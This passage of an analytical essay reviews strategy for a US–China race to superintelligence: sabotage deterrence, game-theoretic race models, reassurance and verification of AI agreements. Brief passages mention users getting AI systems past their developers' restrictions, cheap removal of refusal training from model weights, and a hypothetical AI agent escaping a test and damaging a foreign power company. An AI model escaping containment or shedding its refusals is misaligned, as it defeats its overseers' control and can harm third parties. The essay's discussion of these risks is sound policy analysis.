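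Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes. Mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Rehman and his co-authors call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion lies instead in a bid for total dominance, which a rival may resist in self-defence. Beijing might find that persuasive if it were the one under threat, but it is less clear that Washington would accept it as a justification for an attack on American soil.

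The threat's credibility depends heavily on what the threatening state expects from superintelligence. Suppose Chinese leaders think an American project has a 50% chance of success, and that its success would mean a loss of 300 units for them. Their expected loss from waiting is 150. If an attack would certainly stop the project but carried a 10% chance of a nuclear war in which they would lose 1,000, their expected loss from attacking would be 100, so they might attack. If they thought the project had only a 20% chance of success, their expected loss from waiting would be 60, and the threat would be a bluff.

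Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If it does, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, about a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds.

He describes the 25% as the chance of a delay of at least six months, but by his own definitions that chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that there is such a delay and the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17% of cases, China attacks and does real damage but the United States refuses to yield, and these are the cases most likely to lead to a major war. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, MAIM could fail in a way that does serious harm.

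### When a preventive attack is likely

Sabotaging a rival's AI project would serve the same purpose as preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which the race to AGI might lead to such a war and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

RAND published a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in its framework:

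- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger

A state is most likely to attack a rival's AI project if its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. An attack is less likely if companies and armies adopt the technology slowly, because a state that fell behind would have time to catch up. A high risk of escalation also makes an attack less likely, because a general war could bring the ruin that the attacker was trying to avoid.

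The study also found that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that the leading state would already know what AGI could do and might have better weapons, while a state that was behind would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast. This is a problem for MAIM, which is mainly meant to let the state that is behind restrain the leader. If the leader is more likely to attack, MAIM may need to restrain it most after it has AGI, when its rivals' threats of sabotage are weakest.

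Clark sees a dilemma in these findings for anyone who advises governments. Officials who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it, but they may also become more willing to attack. MAIM faces the same difficulty, because it requires leaders to fear superintelligence enough to make a credible threat, and leaders that fearful may carry it out. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to American racing, and one is to raise China's concern about a race. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, this could raise the risk of war, unless the concern were mainly about accidents that both countries want to avoid.

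The American think tank CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. It recommends this even though it argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. The exercise might show officials how unreliable their evidence would be, but it might also make intervention seem more practical than it is.

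### Preparing to withstand a rival's AI

Another approach is to make AI-enabled attacks less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The proposal draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

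This is deterrence by denial, so it avoids several of MAIM's problems. A government can strengthen its defences without knowing exactly how far its rival has got or deciding which experiment justifies an attack. It also does not have to convince anyone that it would risk nuclear war over a research project. But defences against a superintelligence's inventions may be impossible to plan before anyone knows what those inventions are.

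Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse, and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its society harder to damage, for example by protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and dispersing data centres. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to do much alone, so the other measures have to make an attack unattractive even if a promise fails.

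He wants the United States to keep pace with its rivals in AI rather than dominate the field, and to keep enough ways of retaliating that nobody could expect to get away with an attack. His plan drops the threat to strike first but still relies on a credible threat to retaliate.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a competitive case for treating resilience and risk management as core parts of a national AI strategy. A country that can keep its AI systems running after an attack or accident may do better over time than one that builds them slightly faster.

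Much of Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps. He expects AI to advance quickly in some fields and slowly in others, and thinks many discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. If so, no single breakthrough would let one country dominate. The more likely dangers would be separate attacks and accidents, and sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them. He may be right, but Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that AI systems doing AI research could compress those steps into months. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed this might act dangerously even if it were false.

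The two approaches give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants to disperse and protect them, and the RAND study of preventive attack also recommends this if AGI depends on very large computing facilities. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should put data centres in remote places and not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without using missiles. If progress is gradual, protection probably makes both countries safer, because neither gains much by attacking and each is harder to attack. But if Chinese leaders believed that a recursion was close, an American programme to protect data centres could give them a reason to strike before the protection was in place.

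## Game models of an AI race in which everyone can lose

The danger of losing control of AI, one of the two reasons for threatening sabotage, also affects whether a race is worth winning. Rendall and colleagues warn that an uncontrolled superintelligence could rule states, including the one that made it, so the winner could lose as much as everyone else. Several researchers have used game theory to work out whether this would make governments more careful. Their models leave out most of politics but make it easier to see which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

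### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams that can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

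A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success falls from 1 with no enmity between them to 0 with full enmity, at which point losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.5. That gives the follower almost an even chance of success, while losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3, where the follower would have to abandon safety completely to overtake it. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were half as great, the same lead would let the leader keep its safety at 0.6.

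The table shows the overall chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

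More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. If a team knows it is slightly behind, it can cut safety by exactly as much as it needs to get ahead. Without knowing any team's capability, including its own, it can't tell whether a small cut would change who wins, only that the cut would make its own victory riskier.

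Governments don't always make the race safer by hiding their progress from each other. At half enmity, the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain that when capabilities are published, rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close drastically reduce safety to win. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Kreps's hope that openness will calm the United States and China therefore depends on how close the two would discover they are.

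In their model, Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that teams cannot stay out of the race and that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Later models drop one or both assumptions.

### Whether states would prefer that nobody won

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. An AI powerful enough to defeat a nuclear power would also bring the dangers of preventive war, loss of control and dictatorship at home, and a state would have to get past all three to benefit from winning. Each state would therefore rather not build superintelligence if it could be sure its rival wouldn't either. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

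(The payoff table in their paper does not match this argument. Its numbers make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, probably because two of the entries are the wrong way round.)

The argument depends on the assumption that states want security and put no value on dominance for its own sake. Suppose a state values its present security at 100 and its destruction at 0, and that building superintelligence alone carries a 10% risk of destruction. If victory only preserves the state's security, building is worth 90, so the state would prefer that nobody build. But if dominance is worth an extra 20, building alone is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108, so the state would treat a rival's restraint as an opportunity to win. Katzke and Futerman take the assumption from advocates of racing, who say that the United States must race to protect itself. Using it to criticize those advocates is fair, but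 American documents that call for global dominance give some reason to doubt it.

Even a state that wants only security may race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead itself, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. If it thought the risk of losing control was 40%, it would need to be only 60% sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on a rival can be far from perfect because the race is so dangerous. That follows for a government that already thinks the danger is large, but a government that thinks it is small would need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back.

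*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that the same model can produce either game. Two identical countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a probability x, below 50%, of finishing first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

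For instance, suppose finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 40, and accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12. If the shared harm is less than 12, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is more than 12, each would rather develop normally as long as the other does. The harm therefore only has to exceed what a country can expect to gain by accelerating, not the whole value of winning.

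How confident each country must be that the other will hold back also depends on the cost, c. In this example, the confidence needed is 12 divided by c, so it is 60% if the cost is 20 and 10% if the cost is 120. But no cost would make a country hold back if it were certain that its rival would accelerate. Abraham and her co-authors assume that one accelerating country is enough to bring the full cost on both, so a country that holds back alone gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

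In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. As in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, a country can then restrain a rival by threatening to accelerate permanently if the rival accelerates, but only if there is likely to be time to carry out the threat. With the same prizes and a shared cost of only 5, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI arrives, each country earns 3 if both develop normally and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. The threat keeps both countries at normal speed if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50%. Governments that expect AGI soon will therefore find it harder to restrain each other in this way.

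*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly concludes that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

The fullest treatment of the choice to pause comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint dated May 2026. They reject the common view that a moratorium on superintelligence would always be against a state's self-interest. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and four variables:

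- The capability gap (Δ) is the size of the leader's advantage in things like computing power and research.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, when the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, they allow this cost to be greater than 1.
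- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how far luck can outweigh a lead.

Each state either races or pauses. Pausing makes a state's development slower but completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. Depending on the four variables, the model has four outcomes: both states pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard races, or the two are in a trust game, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to.

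The appendix's formulas give two equal rivals a 50% chance each of winning if both make the same choice. If only one races and σ is 0.1, the racer's chance rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or about 81.8%. This example assumes that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that C is 1.2, which makes a catastrophe a little worse than a safe win is good.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5. Winning by racing is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.67, so racing is worth 0.818 × 0.67, or about 0.55. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.182 × 1 − 0.818 × 0.15 × 1.2, or about 0.04, and racing is worth about 0.25. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get about 0.25 each, although each would have got 0.5 if both had paused.

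The table repeats the calculation with smaller advantages for the winner and everything else unchanged.

| Winner's advantage | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.04 / 0.25 | Both race |
| 0.7 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.37 | Both pause if they trust each other |
| 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.63 | Both pause |

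At 0.7, a state should pause if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will. At 0.1, it should pause whatever the rival does. The states are equally strong and the danger is the same in all three rows, which differ only in how much the loser suffers from the winner's success.

A higher cost of catastrophe, C, has a similar effect. If the winner takes everything, equal rivals can agree to pause once C is above about 1.6, but pausing while a rival races makes sense only once C is above about 8.9. A government that expected uncontrolled superintelligence to kill its whole population might well put the cost higher than that. It should then pause even if its rival did not, which opponents of a slowdown call unilateral disarmament. Abraham and her co-authors get a different answer because in their model one racer is enough to cause the full harm. In Roussel and his co-authors' model, only the winner's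 precautions matter, so a careful state that wins prevents the catastrophe. They admit that this assumes the race ends when one state wins, and that a reckless loser might still build its own superintelligence afterwards.

Greater uncertainty also favours a pause. If σ doubles to 0.2, a state that races while an equal rival pauses has a 68% chance of winning instead of 82%, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and his co-authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas someone always builds it.

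That also makes the mutual pause an odd moratorium, since one state still gets superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk. A real moratorium might leave both states without it. The model can't show whether they would prefer that to a careful race, because it doesn't include how much they value their present situation.

### When a lead makes a race safer

In Armstrong and his co-authors' formula, the leader's safety rises with its lead, which gives some support to the argument that a lead allows more time for safety. A reckless laggard can win in the newer model, but in theirs the laggard never wins when everyone's capability is public, so its recklessness matters only through the pressure it puts on the leader.

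The following results come from putting different leads into the newer formulas, with W = 1, C = 2 and σ = 0.1. A state gains 0.15, in the same units as the lead, by racing instead of pausing.

| Size of the lead | What the states do | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Both pause if they trust each other; otherwise both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.05 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 6% |
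| 0.5 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Under 1% |

A small lead is the worst position in this example. The laggard would have only a 38% chance of winning if both paused, so it has less to lose by racing, and the leader is not far enough ahead to let it. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause and still have a 62% chance of winning. With a lead of 0.5, the laggard races with almost no hope of success. (It would probably give up if racing cost money, which it doesn't in this model.)

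So the leader can be cautious without being overtaken when its lead is larger than what the laggard can gain by cutting corners. In this example, a wide lead is much safer than an unrestrained race between equals, but a race between equals who trust each other is even safer. Different values would change where these boundaries fall.

The laggard is reckless here because it expects to lose everything. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.5 and the lead stays at 0.2, the laggard does better to pause if the leader pauses, and the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. A leader that kept its lead and convinced its rival that defeat would be bearable would therefore face a less desperate opponent. But a promise about how the leader will behave once it has superintelligence runs into the commitment problem, so the winner's advantage may be hard to lower by promises alone.

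*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar result with a model in which states gain knowledge over time and can wait until they understand a technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In that case, keeping a capable rival just behind may be more dangerous than letting it catch up. The paper also finds that making a risky technology safer can make states more willing to use it, which offsets some of the safety gain.

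The size of the gap between rivals may also affect whether they can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological pre-eminence is very valuable, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

Most of these calculations start with one state already in front, so they leave out the risks a country takes while racing for years to gain a safe lead. They also assume that the state in front will slow down when slowing down is in its interest, but its leaders may not recognise when it is.

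### Doubts about the inputs

The 15% risk of catastrophe is a judgement based on surveys that didn't measure it directly. Roussel and his co-authors cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate for extinction was often around 5%. In an earlier survey, respondents gave a combined 31% chance to "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable choice from that range. But respondents estimated the risk from advanced AI in general, while the 15% in the model is the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, on the assumption that pausing removes the risk entirely.

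The model also uses the same 15% risk to set how much speed a state gains by racing. Separating the two changes the results a great deal. If the winner takes everything and racing still gives equal rivals the same speed advantage, but leaders believe the risk is only 1%, a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good before they could agree to pause, compared with 1.6 times at 15%.

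Two of the seven people who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Their affiliation doesn't make the mathematics wrong, and anyone can use the appendix to try less favourable numbers. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, goes further by giving readers sliders for their own estimates of doom. Trying different numbers is probably the right way to use such models, since changing one disputed number can reverse the recommendation.

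Another weakness of these models is that they treat each country as a single decision-maker. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, so the United States may behave more like several of Armstrong's teams than like one. Roussel and his co-authors expect extra players to make a pause harder. They also note that a president who faces an election within four years may care more about staying in office than about the country's long-term interest. Even if two governments both preferred a pause, they might be unable to carry it out.

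Leaders may also not believe in the danger at all, though nearly all of these models assume that both governments see the same risk. One sceptical government is enough to cause a race that the other considers disastrous. If equal rivals are competing for everything and one of them puts the harm from a catastrophe at 2, it would gladly pause with a rival it trusted. But if the other thinks the risk is imaginary, it will race, and the first will do better to race too.

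Roussel and his co-authors argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite public letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the new government institutes that followed it. The polls mostly measure public opinion, and countries give up little by signing a declaration. Most of the government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, and the American ones came from an administration that has since left office.

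## Reassurance, verification and agreements

Two governments that both wanted a pause would still need reason to believe each other's promises. A state that expected to win the race would have to make a harder promise, that it would not use its victory to destroy or subjugate its rivals. If the rivals did not believe this promise, they might attack while they still could. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They define "restraint" as not threatening other states' survival, even if US AI made that easy. In their proposal, the United States would accept limits out of self-interest, because reassuring China would make an attack on the United States less likely. It did the same at times in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

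### Promises that have to outlast a victory

A growing lead in AI would make the commitment problem worse, and Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the United States would gain 5 units by attacking a rival today but lose 10 in trade and reputation by breaking its word, its promise not to attack is believable. If AI raised the gain to 100, the same penalty would be trivial. The penalty might also shrink, because a dominant country depends less on others. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

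Their other main obstacle, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change. Even the president who made the promise may want more once he has the power to take it. But according to New Books Network, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty after a change of leadership or domestic unrest can also enable arms control. Gorbachev's rise seems to fit her argument.

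Spending money on a gesture does not solve either problem. Paying to send troops can prove that a government is determined to defend a province, but an appendix to Patell and Guest shows that such spending cannot prove restraint when a state is about to become dominant. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominance would be worth 70 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 for a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 90, because it would also be protecting its chance to dominate, so it could copy any gesture the restrained government was willing to make.

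A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, which is 70 in this example. With a penalty that large, China still would not know which kind of government it faced, but it would not need to, because neither kind would attack.

The appendix also shows how much doubt a rival can live with. If a preventive war would cost China 20 and American domination would cost it 100, China does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of domination at 20% or less. Patell and Guest conclude that a larger chance of a restrained government turning aggressive could lead to war even after a convincing promise. (They apply this to a penalty that they had already assumed was large enough to stop an aggressive government, in which case the change would not matter. Their conclusion holds only if the penalty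 is too small for the new leaders.)

This threshold helps explain their more hopeful finding, that restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are uncertain. If Chinese leaders were sure the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the United States would have to persuade them that it was no more than 20% likely to abuse that advantage. But they might see only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if it is. They would then do better to wait even if they thought the United States was 80% likely to abuse the advantage, because the overall chance of abuse would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. Modest reassurance might be enough, and it would have to last only until China caught up. Kreps, however, fears that uncertain governments will assume the worst, and nobody outside Beijing knows what Chinese leaders believe.

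### Giving up the means to attack

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. An aggressive US government might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the country it was attacking at the same time. Deciding how many chips would be enough is harder, since a stake that looks enormous today might matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

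No penalty would be necessary if American AI could not help with an attack, or always refused to. But this is very hard to ensure, since users already get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Ordinary scientific research by AI might also produce a weapon that works without any AI. A system that refuses to attack might still help build a successor that does not refuse. Each generation would have to pass the refusal on to the next, and Patell and Guest point out that making an AI's goals this permanent could stop people from correcting a dangerous AI.

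Weapons could also have limits, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. The missile only has to track its location, whereas a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect the attack, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to fool it. But a state that reassures a rival this way cannot use the missile to deter that rival.

Other steps need no new technology. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. A consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 Senate bill on war powers defined a significant conflict partly as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI attack might fall outside that definition because it involved no troops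 or ended within days. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

Patell and Guest think that none of these measures would be enough alone but that several together might be. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more cautious. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments trust actions more than words, so racing hard may make a country's assurances less convincing.

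### Why arms control is rare

A rival also has to be able to check most of these promises. A state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they like, but inspectors who can find hidden weapons also learn things that would help their own side attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model to explain why this problem makes agreements to limit weapons so rare. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the other side was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat.

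Suppose a state would gain 30 by cheating on an agreement undetected and lose 20 if its rival found out. It will comply only if the chance of discovery is at least 60%. The rival's spies provide a 30% chance, so the agreement needs inspections. But inspectors also learn things of military value, so every 10 points they add to the chance of discovery make an attack worth 4 more to the rival. The rival values the agreement at 50 and an attack without inspections at 40. At a 60% chance of discovery, an attack is worth 52, and the rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. The inspected state can safely allow only a 55% chance, which is too low to stop it from cheating. If inspectors learned half as much of military value, any chance between 60% and 80% would satisfy both sides.

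Iraq is probably the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Earlier investigators thought he wanted to keep Iran afraid of weapons he no longer had. He may have wanted both to do that and to protect himself.

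Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch being built, but failed to limit armies and aircraft. Britain opposed inspections of those forces partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had.

In negotiating the INF treaty with the Soviet Union, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later devised a sensor for a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This suggests that better technology can sometimes make an agreement possible even when neither side trusts the other.

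### What inspectors could see of an AI project

AI is easy to observe in some ways and very hard in others.

| | What outsiders can see | What they may miss | What closer inspection could expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Sales and exports of the most advanced types | Smuggled or secretly made chips | Who is using them, including the armed forces |
| Data centres | Their size, power supply and cooling | Whether they are serving customers or training a new model | Weak points that an attacker could use |
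| Models | Published models and test results | Secret models and later changes | The developer's methods, or the model itself |

A treaty limiting the number of large data centres would resemble the battleship treaties, because spies and satellites could do much of the checking. But counting data centres would not show what they were doing, and as Arnold noted, better algorithms can matter as much as computing power. To learn more, inspectors would need close access to the models. This would carry a risk that missile inspections do not, because an inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would have the whole model.

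Researchers are trying to design an equivalent of the missile sensor for AI. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would receive a digital fingerprint of the snapshot, and the developer would later have to show that a permitted training run had produced the snapshot. The design is meant to keep the model and its training data confidential.

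Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of a country's registered chips were working on a forbidden project, a random check of 50 would find at least one of them about 92% of the time. The check would miss unregistered chips, so someone would also have to track chips from the factory onwards.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers of verification. Some layers would rely on security features inside chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, such as whistle-blowers. Cheating would be harder because a state would have to defeat every layer. But they acknowledge that most of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

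Patell and Guest cite this work but are cautious about how much it could help with restraint. China would need to know that the American systems it could see were harmless and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A system that passed inspection might not stay harmless, because anyone with its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Another proposal would build adjustable limits into the chips themselves, but its designers said in 2025 that this might take several years to develop.

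Verification seems most likely to work for a limit on how much computing power a state may use to train one model, and least likely to work for a promise about what a government will do with the model afterwards.

### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely both sectors use it. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both are widespread. An inspector can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's army, but one who examined the country's AI might learn about both its weapons and its most valuable companies.

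They would therefore give up on limiting AI and try to keep military AI recognisable. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could agree to put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and submit to audits. Rockets are a precedent. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the launchers above ground. They did this for military and engineering reasons, but the change also made missiles and launchers easy to tell apart.

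Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt its rules before they could buy its members' military AI. Nuclear exporters used a similar rule to keep sensitive technology from India until 2008. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. Kreps and colleagues cite the American chemical industry, which accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

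A watermark can show that a system is military, but a system without one could still be military. A suspicious member would therefore still want to inspect its rivals' civilian AI, which brings back the problem the cartel was supposed to avoid. The threat of exclusion would also be weak against China, which Vaynman and Volpe expect to keep up with the United States despite American controls on chips.

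They acknowledge that their plan needs favourable conditions. It would fail if the first state with AGI could eliminate its rivals, or if a state that cheated could keep a large advantage secret for long. Patell and Guest worry about such a world. The cartel would help its members see what their rivals were building, which might prevent some of the false alarms that drive a security dilemma, but it would not stop them from arming.

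### Agreements that limit nothing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque and help them communicate. She explains that it is not arms control because it does not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them, or include verification or enforcement.

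If an American AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power company, Washington could call to say that nobody had ordered an attack. A real attacker would say the same, so the call would prove little by itself. But Washington could also send technical details that helped Chinese engineers stop the damage, which an attacker would have good reason to withhold. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, proposes starting with dangers from criminals, terrorists and other nonstate actors, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, which benefit neither government.

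These measures are popular partly because they are easy to adopt. Lawfare notes that an American president can adopt them without congressional approval. They can help prevent a war that neither side wants, but they offer little protection against a government that has decided to attack or thinks it is about to lose its last chance to do so.

### What a state loses by breaking its word

| Proposal | What a state would lose by breaking its word |
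| --- | --- |
| Public promise of restraint | Reputation, and perhaps votes |
| AI chips held abroad | The chips |
| AI or weapons that cannot attack | Nothing, since the aim is to make breaking the promise impossible |
| Inspected limits on AI | The other side's restraint, which could mean an arms race or war |
| AI cartel | Technology and customers |
| Incident channel | The chance of being believed next time |

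Most of these penalties involve no force. The clearest exception is the penalty for breaking an inspected limit, and even that need not involve force. Coe and Vaynman allow the punishment for cheating to be an invasion, sanctions or a new arms race, because all three serve the same function in their model. The difference between them matters for the claim that peace requires a threat of force, because China could respond to American cheating by building more data centres instead of attacking.

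A penalty deters violations only if the other side believes it will be imposed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiations. A government that expects no response to a violation has less reason to comply.

The Center for American Progress, which favours talks with China, says such talks require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. Self-interest is probably enough for an incident channel, because both sides gain from using it honestly. A limit on AI would also need a penalty for cheating if the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because otherwise each would gain by cheating.

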